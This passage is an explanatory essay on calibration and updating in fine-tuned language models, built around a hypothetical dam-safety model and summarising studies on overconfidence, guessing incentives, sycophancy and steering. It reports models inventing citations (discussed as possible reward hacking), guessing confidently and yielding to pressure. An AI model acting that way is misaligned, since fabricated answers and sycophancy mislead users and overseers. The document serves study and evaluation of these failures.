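Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 95 per cent confidence and 60 of them are right. These answers all fall in one bin, so the ECE is |0.60 − 0.95| = 0.35. If the model also gives 100 answers at 65 per cent confidence and 60 of those are right, the ECE falls to 0.20, although the first 100 answers are as unreliable as before.

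A model can also have a perfect ECE when its confidence can't help anyone find the wrong answers. For example, if it gives 60 per cent confidence to every answer and is right 60 per cent of the time, its ECE is zero. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), does penalise this. It is 0.36 for the 100 answers at 95 per cent, 0.24 if the model gives them all 60 per cent, and 0.0025 if it gives 95 per cent to the right answers and 5 per cent to the wrong ones.

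One dam is not enough to measure calibration. A perfectly calibrated model should be wrong on about two of every hundred answers it gives with 0.98 confidence, so a single wrong answer doesn't show that it is miscalibrated. The tester again needs other dams whose condition someone has checked, although fine-tuning may have changed the model's confidence less about those dams than about this one.

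### Token probability, stated confidence and tone

A model's confidence can mean the probability the network gives to a token such as "safe", the figure the model writes when asked how sure it is, or how assured its wording sounds. These can differ widely. If a user asks for an obscure person's birthday, a calibrated model might give each date a probability of about 0.3 per cent. The software still samples one date, and the reader sees it stated without qualification.

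Fine-tuning on a narrow corpus directly changes the token probability, because the loss is computed from it. It also directly changes the tone, since training on reports containing "without any doubt" makes the model more likely to produce those words. It directly changes stated confidence, the percentage the model outputs, only if the reports contain such percentages. Otherwise, any change in stated confidence is a side effect and may be larger or smaller than the change in the token probability.

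The starting model is probably already overconfident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open-weight models before and after instruction tuning on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) for two of them, with the chat template applied to the tuned versions.

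| Measure of confidence | Llama 3.1 70B, before | Llama 3.1 70B, after | Gemma 3 27B, before | Gemma 3 27B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's token | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Probability of "true" when asked if an answer is correct | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Stated percentage | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Choice from "very low" to "very high" | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.46 |

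Across the six models, tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points, but it also raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of the token probabilities by 0.13, and the chat template added another 0.03. The explicit confidence measures were also inconsistent. When the models were asked about each of the four options separately, their average confidences added up to between 135 and 315 per cent, although only one option could be right. A dam model might therefore give 95 per cent confidence that the dam is safe in one conversation and 60 per cent confidence that it is unsafe in another. A tester can check for this by asking both questions and seeing whether the answers add up to 100 per cent.

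A common correction is to compute the probabilities at a different temperature. Kumaran and colleagues needed a temperature of 3.3 to calibrate Gemma 3 12B on their questions about cities. At that temperature, a raw probability of 0.98 for one of two options becomes 0.76. The correction may not work on other questions. In one test of a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a temperature chosen on the training task raised the ECE on a different set of questions from 0.13 to 0.41.

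### What the model knew before fine-tuning

That test comes from *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, in which Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied how a model's earlier knowledge affects its calibration. They sampled the model's answers to decide which training questions it already knew, then built six training sets of equal size, ranging from all unfamiliar questions to all known ones. Their main experiments used Llama 3 8B and a set of multiple-choice science questions.

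When the model trained on known questions, its accuracy on new questions levelled off after about 200 steps, but its confidence kept rising. When it trained on unfamiliar questions, accuracy and confidence rose together. Replacing even a fifth of the unfamiliar questions with known ones made calibration worse. After 600 steps on known questions, the model's average confidence was above 85 per cent for both right and wrong answers. The pattern also appeared in three other models and with full fine-tuning.

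The gradient of the loss may explain much of this, because it keeps raising the probability of answers the model already gets right. This teaches the model no new science but may make it more confident on other questions, including those it gets wrong. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues reduced the expected calibration error from 0.11 to 0.03, without reducing accuracy, by penalising high confidence only on questions the model already knew.

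They did not test a narrow corpus, so what follows is an inference. Suppose 100 firms each fine-tune a copy of the same model on reports that call the firm's own dam safe. The starting model already gives "safe" a probability of 0.9 for each dam, and 90 of the dams are safe, so it is perfectly calibrated on these dams. Fine-tuning raises the probability to 0.99 in every copy, but 90 dams are still safe, so the expected calibration error (ECE) rises from 0 to 0.09. Training on reports that repeat the model's existing answer has made it overconfident.

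Suppose the starting model gives "safe" a probability of only 0.3, and the reports contradict it. Confidence in the new verdict should rise as the model learns it, as it did with unfamiliar questions. But that confidence would be well calibrated only if the reports are right. Copies that answer "safe" at 0.99 are calibrated if 99 of the 100 dams are safe, but their ECE is 0.69 if only 30 are. In the experiments, the training answers were correct, and "unfamiliar" meant that the model couldn't reliably give the answer, not that it favored the opposite answer.

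A verdict that contradicts the model also soon becomes familiar. If the model learns it from the first few hundred reports, the rest are known data, and further training mostly adds confidence. The two kinds of corpus may therefore have different effects early in fine-tuning but similar effects by the end. The tester could check this by saving copies of the model throughout fine-tuning and comparing each copy's confidence in the verdict with its accuracy on other dams.

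### Confident guesses about unfamiliar things

Learning facts can also make a model overconfident about things its training never covered. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, with 44 million weights, on invented biographies that gave details such as each person's birthplace, university and employer. They then tested it on 16,000 people who were not in the biographies.

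A model that knows nothing about a person should spread its probability according to how common each answer is. With 100 equally common birthplaces, this gives a loss of ln 100, or about 4.6. If the model instead puts 90 per cent on one city and is right once in 100 times, its average loss is about 6.8. A model is therefore overconfident if its loss is higher than it would be with no knowledge.

The loss on unseen people rose above that level, reflecting confident errors, at about the time the model began to learn facts about the people in its training data. The model was still less confident about unseen people than about those it had read about, so its confidence still carried some information.

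These errors also slowed later learning. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned the model on new people, it started with confident wrong guesses that took many steps to overcome, and it quickly lost some of what it had known. In the dam example, suppose the firm fine-tunes again on texts that say "unsafe", and each step moves the log odds in proportion to the slope of the loss. A model that starts with a probability of 0.999 for "safe" would need about two and a half times as many steps to reach even odds as one that starts at 0.9.

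The dam model may be worse at telling familiar cases from unfamiliar ones, because its reports all give the same verdict, while the biographies gave different people different birthplaces. The tester can check this by asking both the fine-tuned model and the starting model about a dam that doesn't exist. If the fine-tuned model calls it safe with high confidence and the starting model asks which dam the tester means, the fine-tuned model's confidence about the real dam deserves less trust.

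### An answer in the model's own turn

A model's confidence in an answer also depends on where the answer appears. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put the same answer in either the model's own turn or the user's message, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. They did this for every option, so the model was often judging an answer it would not have chosen.

The six models were more confident when the answer appeared as their own, by an average of 16 percentage points for the probability of "true", 18 for a stated percentage and 27 for a choice of words. Their expected calibration error (ECE) was also higher in that condition. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points. The effect varied a lot between models and was only 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B's stated percentages. Wording may explain some of the effect, because the percentage question referred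 to "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other.

This matters when evidence arrives after the model has answered. Suppose the dam model gives "safe" a probability of 0.98, and the report on the cracks should divide the odds by 20, lowering the probability to 0.71. If seeing its own earlier "safe" multiplies the model's odds by four, it starts from 0.995 and ends at 0.91. To the engineer, the model would seem to have barely updated, although it divided the odds by the full 20. The extra confidence came from having the earlier answer in the conversation, which adds no information about the wall.

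Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma 3 12B's final confidence with that of a Bayesian observer who saw the same advice. Positive numbers in the table mean overconfidence in the first answer, and negative numbers mean underconfidence.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Supporting | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Opposing | −0.30 | +0.09 |

The model overreacted to opposing advice and was too attached to its own answer. When both the advice and the answer were visible, these errors partly cancelled out, so the model looked fairly well calibrated. Asking in a new conversation with only the crack report separates the two errors. If the earlier answer has to be included, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend putting it in the user's message, which reduced overconfidence in their experiments.

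### Rewards for guessing

Some of the overconfidence may come from how developers train and grade models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that pretraining produces some false statements even when the training texts contain no errors, and that common tests then reward guessing.

The first part of the argument concerns facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. In a simplified setting, a calibrated model's rate of false answers should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If this carries over to fine-tuning, the dam model should be reliable about the reports' verdict, which appears 2,000 times in its training data, and less reliable about a seepage reading that appears in one report. It could then reproduce the reports' verdict accurately but support it with fabricated measurements.

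The second part is about scoring. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is only 10 per cent sure still gains 0.1 points on average by guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose taking away t/(1 − t) points for each error and stating this in the question. A model with probability q of being right then expects

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is more than zero only if q is greater than t. With t at 0.75, an error costs three points, and the model should answer only if it is more than 75 per cent sure.

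A later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tests the incentive on four commercial models and 4,326 factual questions. The researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. For GPT-5, this reduced accuracy from 49 to 42 per cent but raised the average score from 0.05 to 0.28 when there was a one-point penalty for each error. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method. When the questions included a stated penalty of three or nine points per error, all four models scored below zero without this method, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

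Others accept the incentive but dispute how much it explains. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says that grading amplifies false answers, but that fundamental limits and flawed data guarantee some anyway. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that false answers are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. These positions are fairly close, since a model that abstains more often makes fewer errors but also answers fewer questions.

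It is less clear whether rewards cause the guessing. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested twelve versions of open-weight models from different stages of training. Invented citations rose from 4.8 per cent before post-training to 56.7 per cent after it, and asking for citations increased them far more in the post-trained models. Contrary to Naboulsi's prediction, they did not rise most where inventing a source was most tempting. Naboulsi concludes that rewards are a possible but unproven cause, since models might also invent sources just by following instructions to provide them. Settling the question would require changing the reward during training.

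Fine-tuning on the dam reports involves no grading, so this incentive could affect the dam model only through the model it was fine-tuned from. But the reports themselves have a similar effect. If none of them ends with "we could not determine whether the dam is safe", each verdict the model trains on makes that answer less likely.

With the scoring rule, the tester can also detect a change in confidence that doesn't change the verdict. The tester asks whether the dam is safe and sets t at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 in separate conversations, with and without the crack report. A model whose confidence that the dam is safe is 0.98 should answer "safe" every time. If the report lowers its confidence to 0.71, it should still answer at 0.5 but abstain at 0.75 and 0.9. The tester should also run the test on the starting model, because a model that ignores the scoring rule will answer every time, even if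 the report lowers its confidence.

### What confidence says about an unmoved answer

If the dam model reads the crack report and still answers "safe", its confidence in that answer doesn't show whether it took the report into account. The table gives four possible cases, all for a report that should divide the odds that the dam is safe by 20.

| Probability of "safe" before | Probability of "safe" after | Share of evidence used |
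|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0% |
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 100% |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0% |
| 0.968 | 0.60 | 100% |

The first two models are equally confident after the report, but only the second used it. The same is true of the last two, so a model that sounds unsure hasn't necessarily used the report.

Training can lower a model's confidence without making it weigh evidence. Label smoothing, one of the penalties that Wang and colleagues used, lowers the target probability for the correct token from 100 per cent to, say, 90 per cent and spreads the rest over the other tokens. Applied to every verdict in the dam corpus, it would teach the model to give "safe" a probability of about 90 per cent whatever the report described. The model would be less confident but no more responsive to reports of cracks. Hyperfitting can cause the opposite problem, since it produces low-entropy predictions, which are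 highly confident without new evidence to justify them.

A model's confidence helps to predict whether it will change its answer. Kumaran and colleagues hid Gemma 3 12B's first answer from it and then gave it advice that disagreed with that answer. To keep its answer more often than not, the model needed a confidence of 0.77 when the adviser was 50 per cent accurate, 0.92 at 60 per cent and 0.96 at 70 per cent. A Bayesian observer would need only 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, because it would switch only if the adviser was more likely to be right. In many of the cases where Gemma switched, its first answer was correct.

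## Training a model to stay responsive to evidence

Suppose the tests show that the dam model ignores reports of cracks, and the firm decides to train it again from the starting model. Its developers can change the corpus, the training procedure or how the finished model uses its prompt, or train the model to update on new evidence. Most published remedies were designed for related problems, such as forgotten facts or sycophancy, so the case for using them on a narrow corpus rests partly on reasoning.

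### Making the findings matter

The simplest change is to vary the wording of the training texts. O'Neill's team found that this helps a model use a conclusion and not only repeat it. But if 2,000 differently worded reports all end in "safe", the model can still learn to predict that ending without using the findings.

A model learns to use the findings only if some reports reach a different verdict because their findings differ. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 reports conclude "unsafe" and give the reasons first, such as a widening crack or muddy seepage. As in the earlier example with 200 such reports, using the findings lowers the loss. A model that ignores them can do no better than give "safe" a probability of 0.8 every time.

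The slopes of the loss show what changes. When the model gives "safe" a probability of 0.8, each "safe" report pushes the logit of "safe" up by 0.2, and each "unsafe" report pushes it down by 0.8. Averaged over the corpus, the pushes cancel:

0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0

The general push towards "safe" therefore stops at 0.8, whereas it never stops with the original corpus. After that, training can lower the loss only if the model uses something that distinguishes the two kinds of report.

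The developers have to make sure that the model bases its verdict on the findings. If one inspector wrote all the "unsafe" reports, the model could learn to rely on the inspector's name instead. Matched pairs of reports, with the same layout, length and inspector but different findings and verdicts, would prevent this. Real reports on other dams are a better source than invented failures of this dam, even ones labeled hypothetical, because Slocum's models learned plausible falsehoods from documents that carried a disclaimer.

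Making 20 per cent of the reports "unsafe" also sets the model's default probability that a dam is safe to 0.8. If only 2 per cent of such dams are really unsafe, that default is too low. A crack report that should divide the odds of safety by 20 would take the model to 0.17, when the right answer, starting from 0.98, is 0.71. A smaller share of "unsafe" reports would reduce this error but give the model fewer of them to learn from.

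All this follows from the loss, but nobody appears to have tested it on a corpus like the dam reports. The nearest experiment is in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, where moderate inconsistency in the training documents helped models balance memory and prompt. But those documents disagreed about facts, and did not reach different verdicts from different evidence. An older paper, *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), suggests another addition. When every class of training example was equally common, no model kept the ability to both learn from its prompt and store classes in its weights. The proposed solution was a skewed mixture, in which a model can memorise the few common classes but has to rely on the prompt for the many rare ones. For the dam model, the rare classes could be several hundred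 other dams with one report each.

Mixing in general text is also worthwhile because it reduces stray mentions of the dam, though it may weaken the conclusion. It does little to help the model respond to inspection findings, because few web pages contain both an inspection and a verdict.

### Learning new facts without losing old ones

Fine-tuning can damage a model's knowledge of facts that the corpus never mentions, including facts about other dams. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues measured this in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), using simple facts such as the country a town is in. They asked Qwen 2.5 1.5B each question 20 times, with different worked examples in the prompt. A fact counted as known if the model always answered correctly and unknown if it never did. They then trained the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested it on known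 facts they had held out of training.

During the first epoch or two, the model learned the question format and answered 93 per cent of the held-out questions correctly. As it then learned the unknown facts, its accuracy fell by about 15 points, to 78 per cent. When the researchers trained only on known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96 per cent, so learning new facts, rather than fine-tuning itself, caused the drop. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, lost 11 to 12 points.

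The team compared several remedies, each at its best setting.

| Training method | Held-out known facts | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay, which shrinks all weights | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Penalty for moving away from earlier weights | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| The same, but stricter for weights that known facts depend on | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 83.4% | 94.8% |
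| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |
| Updating only the attention layers | 93.1% | 1.0% |

In self-distillation, the developers train the model for one epoch on known facts and then freeze a copy of it, called the teacher. For the rest of training, the loss includes a second term that grows as the model's predictions move away from the teacher's. Running every training text through the teacher as well adds computation. The penalties on weights limit how far the weights move, regardless of how that affects the model's predictions.

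Updating only the attention layers preserved old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones. This method suits a firm that wants the model to write in the style of the firm's reports without storing their verdict in its weights. The paper is inconsistent about how strict the restriction has to be. Updating all the attention weights worked in its small model, but its discussion of larger models says that developers must update only one of the attention matrices.

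Both methods also worked on ordinary instruction data. After 15,000 training examples, standard fine-tuning left accuracy on held-out facts 7.4 points below the peak, compared with 1.7 points for self-distillation and 0.9 points for attention-only training. A language model rated the self-distilled model's answers above the reference answers 52.3 per cent of the time, compared with 50.5 per cent for standard fine-tuning and 47.2 per cent for attention-only training.

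To find the cause of the forgetting, Kaplan's team taught the model facts about invented towns. Some towns had realistic names, such as Bergadena (a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes as names. With a million invented towns, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the new towns had realistic names, and by no more than 4 points when they had codes. A lack of storage space can't easily explain the difference, because the number of new facts was the same.

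Their explanation treats each subject as a vector, k. To a first approximation, one training step on a new fact changes the score of an answer for an old subject by

change in score = η × (push on that answer) × (k_new · k_old)

where η is the learning rate. The last factor is large for Bergadena and Milan, and small for a random code and Milan. By this account, other dams with similar names or descriptions are most at risk from the dam corpus, so the developers should check those first.

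The researchers did not test how their models responded to evidence, but the self-distillation loss suggests that it would help there too. In the earlier example, training on two "safe" reports pushed up a model's probabilities of 0.9 after a clean inspection and 0.3 after one that found cracks. Suppose that model is the teacher. If the two terms of the loss have equal weight, and the teacher's predictions are used at a temperature of 1, the loss is lowest at

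p = (1 + q) / 2

where q is the teacher's probability. This gives 0.95 and 0.65, so the cracks would still shift the log odds by about three quarters as much as they do in the teacher. Kaplan's team used a temperature of 0.5, which would change the figures. The extra term also applies only to the training texts, so it offers no direct protection for kinds of evidence that the reports never mention.

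### Training on examples of good updating

Developers can also show the model examples of reasonable changes of mind. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) does this with a simulated flight-booking assistant. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, stops and price, and the assistant has to infer how much the user cares about each of these features.

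Because there were only 624 possible users, the researchers could calculate the best recommendation after every round with Bayes' rule. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on these Bayesian recommendations, many of which were wrong in the early rounds, and another copy on the flights users wanted. The table shows accuracy after five rounds. The Bayesian calculation reached 81 per cent, and guessing would give 33 per cent.

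| Model | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

A Bayesian teacher, though often wrong, works better than one that is always right because its recommendations are the best available from what the assistant has seen. In the first round, nothing in the prompt reveals the correct flight, so training on that flight rewards confidence that the evidence can't support. Similarly, the verdicts in inspection reports should reflect what the findings justified at the time, even if the dam later turned out to be fine.

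The skill carried over to other tasks. On hotel recommendations, which the models had not trained on, Gemma's accuracy was 66 per cent after Bayesian training, 53 per cent after training on correct answers and 37 per cent before either kind of training. On a shopping task with real products, its accuracy was 73, 61 and 54 per cent respectively.

In a follow-up study, *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked inside the Gemma models to see whether they had learned more than the right outputs. The Bayesian-trained model chose the same flight as the explicit calculation 84 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the model trained on correct answers. Linear probes recovered estimates of the user's preferences from the middle layers of both models, but more accurately from the Bayesian-trained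 one. When the researchers fed each model's recovered estimates into the calculation, they found that the Bayesian-trained model was about as accurate as its estimates allowed, while the other model did not use all the information in its estimates. Transplanting the Bayesian-trained model's estimates into the other model improved its choices, though not to the Bayesian-trained model's level.

This is good evidence that training can improve updating, but every simulated user was new, so the models had no strong belief stored in their weights to overcome. The dam model has such a belief, and it is still unknown whether Bayesian training would help it. A sensible experiment would be to add Bayesian training examples to the dam corpus and rerun the graded series of reports.

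Training may also transfer less well than the flight results suggest. Park and colleagues fine-tuned five models on their retraction tasks. On questions where the answer should stay the same, average accuracy rose by 32 to 53 points when the training and test questions came from the same set. Training on the simple candidate-selection task raised average accuracy by only 2 to 6 points on the other three sets, and lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on one of them by 10.8 points. The dam model should therefore train on revisions that involve inspections as well as on generic puzzles.

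### The cost of teaching resistance

A company might instead worry that its model gives in too easily, and train it to resist persuasion. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) reports that training in only one direction overcorrected. Llama 3.1 70B originally adopted misinformation in 61 per cent of cases. Training it only to resist bad corrections lowered this to 15 per cent, but the model then rejected good corrections too. Training it only to accept good corrections raised the rate to 86 per cent.

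The researchers had two models debate trivia questions, branched each conversation into several possible replies, and scored each reply by how many correct answers followed from it. Training on a balanced mixture of resisting and accepting replies lowered the misinformation rate to 23 per cent. Across three models, it also raised accuracy from 49 to 64 per cent on an even mix of good and bad corrections.

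The trained models tended to switch to a proposed answer when they gave it a high probability and their own answer a low one. This behavior is reasonable for trivia but could fail after narrow fine-tuning. If extra epochs have raised the probability of the answer "safe" to 0.999, a model that compares probabilities will reject nearly every correction, even when the evidence for it is good.

Ma and colleagues, whose measures of unsupported yielding and rational updating were described earlier, found a more persistent trade-off between the two in August 2026. Training Llama 3.1 8B to resist pressure lowered its yielding on a fact-checking task by 32.9 points, but also lowered its updating by 53.7 points. Training it to update on mathematics questions raised updating by 15.0 points and yielding by 11.7. The trade-off was common, but on questions about obscure facts, training the same model to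 resist pressure improved both measures.

Training on both goals together helped, but the trade-off remained in 7 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. This result looks less encouraging than the one from balanced training on trivia debates, though the two studies define a good correction differently. In the debates it was a correct answer from another speaker, while Ma's team supplied a reference note.

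The two behaviours seem to share parts of the network. On one dataset, of the 50 neurons most involved in each, between 32 and 45 were the same, depending on the model. Ma and colleagues therefore tried steering the models without retraining them. They estimated one direction in the activations for yielding and another for updating, then removed from each the part that overlapped with the other:

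v′_yield = v_yield − (projection of v_yield onto v_update)

and likewise for updating. Before this step, 5 of 36 steering settings improved updating without increasing yielding, and after it 10 did. The gains were modest and came from one multiple-choice dataset, and Llama 3.1 had fewer successful settings than before. The researchers present this as a preliminary exploration. For now, a firm that trains its model against sycophancy should measure both rates before and after.

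### Adjusting a model without retraining it

Some methods change how strongly a finished model relies on its prompt. Context-aware decoding runs the model with and without the document and amplifies the difference between the two predictions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models*, found this unreliable for large models and took the difference from two small ones instead. They trained one small model to follow the prompt and another to follow its memory, then computed each token's score as

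large model's score + α × (prompt-follower's score − memory-follower's score)

A positive α makes the large model rely more on the prompt, and a negative α makes it rely less. The small models need the same vocabulary as the large one, and all three have to run for every token.

Llama 3 70B scored 38 unaided on a difficulty-weighted scale from 0 to 100 for following the prompt. It scored 37 with context-aware decoding, 53 with an instruction to use the prompt, and 67 with the two small models. Qwen 2.5 72B scored 43 unaided, and 68, 52 and 89 with the same three methods, in that order.

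These scores need careful reading because the researchers deliberately changed correct answers in the prompts to false ones and gave credit for repeating them. Some of the false answers were absurd, replacing the correct answer with a different kind of thing. Qwen followed those 24 per cent of the time before steering and 85 per cent after it. A firm that raised α until the dam model accepted reports of cracks might find that the model also accepted absurd reports.

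The same danger applies to any method that simply increases the prompt's influence. Even before any adjustment, Slocum's starting model often adopted a falsehood from a single web page. Sun and colleagues warn that relying more on the prompt is harmful when a task calls for the model's own knowledge. Changing individual attention heads is also imprecise, since Fouilhé and colleagues cite earlier findings that heads can switch between favouring the prompt and favouring memory when the conflict changes slightly.

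The firm can also keep the 2,000 reports out of the model's weights and store them in a searchable collection. Software then adds the relevant reports to the prompt with each question. An engineer can see which reports the answer draws on, withdraw a faulty one, and notice that 1,900 of the reports restate the same survey.

Retrieval puts the conflicting evidence in the prompt but doesn't resolve the conflict. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, searched the web for answers to unambiguous factual questions and found conflicting answers among the top ten results for about 25 per cent of them. People who judged these conflicts most often chose the answer with the most support. That would be a poor rule for the dam, where one new inspection may deserve more weight than all the older reports together. A search that returns only ten reports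 might also miss the new inspection among 2,000 favourable ones, so the software should rank recent findings highly and remove duplicates.

Fine-tuning models on people's explanations of how they chose an answer slightly improved the models' answers. One model's exact-match rate was 52.6 per cent with worked examples in the prompt and 54.7 per cent after fine-tuning.

### A short acceptance test

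Before using the retrained model, the firm should test whether it ignores good evidence and whether it accepts bad evidence. The cases below assume that the model initially gives "safe" a probability of 0.98 and that each genuine crack report should divide the odds of "safe" by 20. The firm should run each case in a new conversation.

| Text added to the prompt | Probability of "safe" should be | Failure it detects |
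|---|---|---|
| Crack measurements, with no verdict | About 0.71 | Ignoring evidence |
| The same, plus a second independent report | About 0.11 | Ignoring evidence |
| "Are you sure? I think it's unsafe." | About 0.98 | Yielding to pressure |
| An alarming report about a different dam | About 0.98 | Accepting any document |
| A crack report, then a notice that the gauge was faulty and the report is withdrawn | About 0.98 | Failing to revise after a retraction |

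The false documents need a flaw that the model could notice, such as the wrong dam or an impossible measurement. If a forged report looks exactly like a real one, believing it is not a mistake.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) describes two further checks that don't require developers to know the correct probability. First, rearranging the same evidence should not change the final answer. Second, when the prompt contains both a finding and its reverse, the combined change in the odds should equal the product of the two separate changes. Without written reasoning, Qwen3 missed the second check by 7.5 decibans, a factor of about 5.7 in the odds, and further training reduced the error.

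The firm should set the pass marks in advance and score the two failures separately, because averaging them could make a model that always says "safe" look half acceptable. The cases should include dams that the developers left out of training. There should also be many cases, because a model that passes 45 of 50 could have a true pass rate anywhere from about 78 to 97 per cent.
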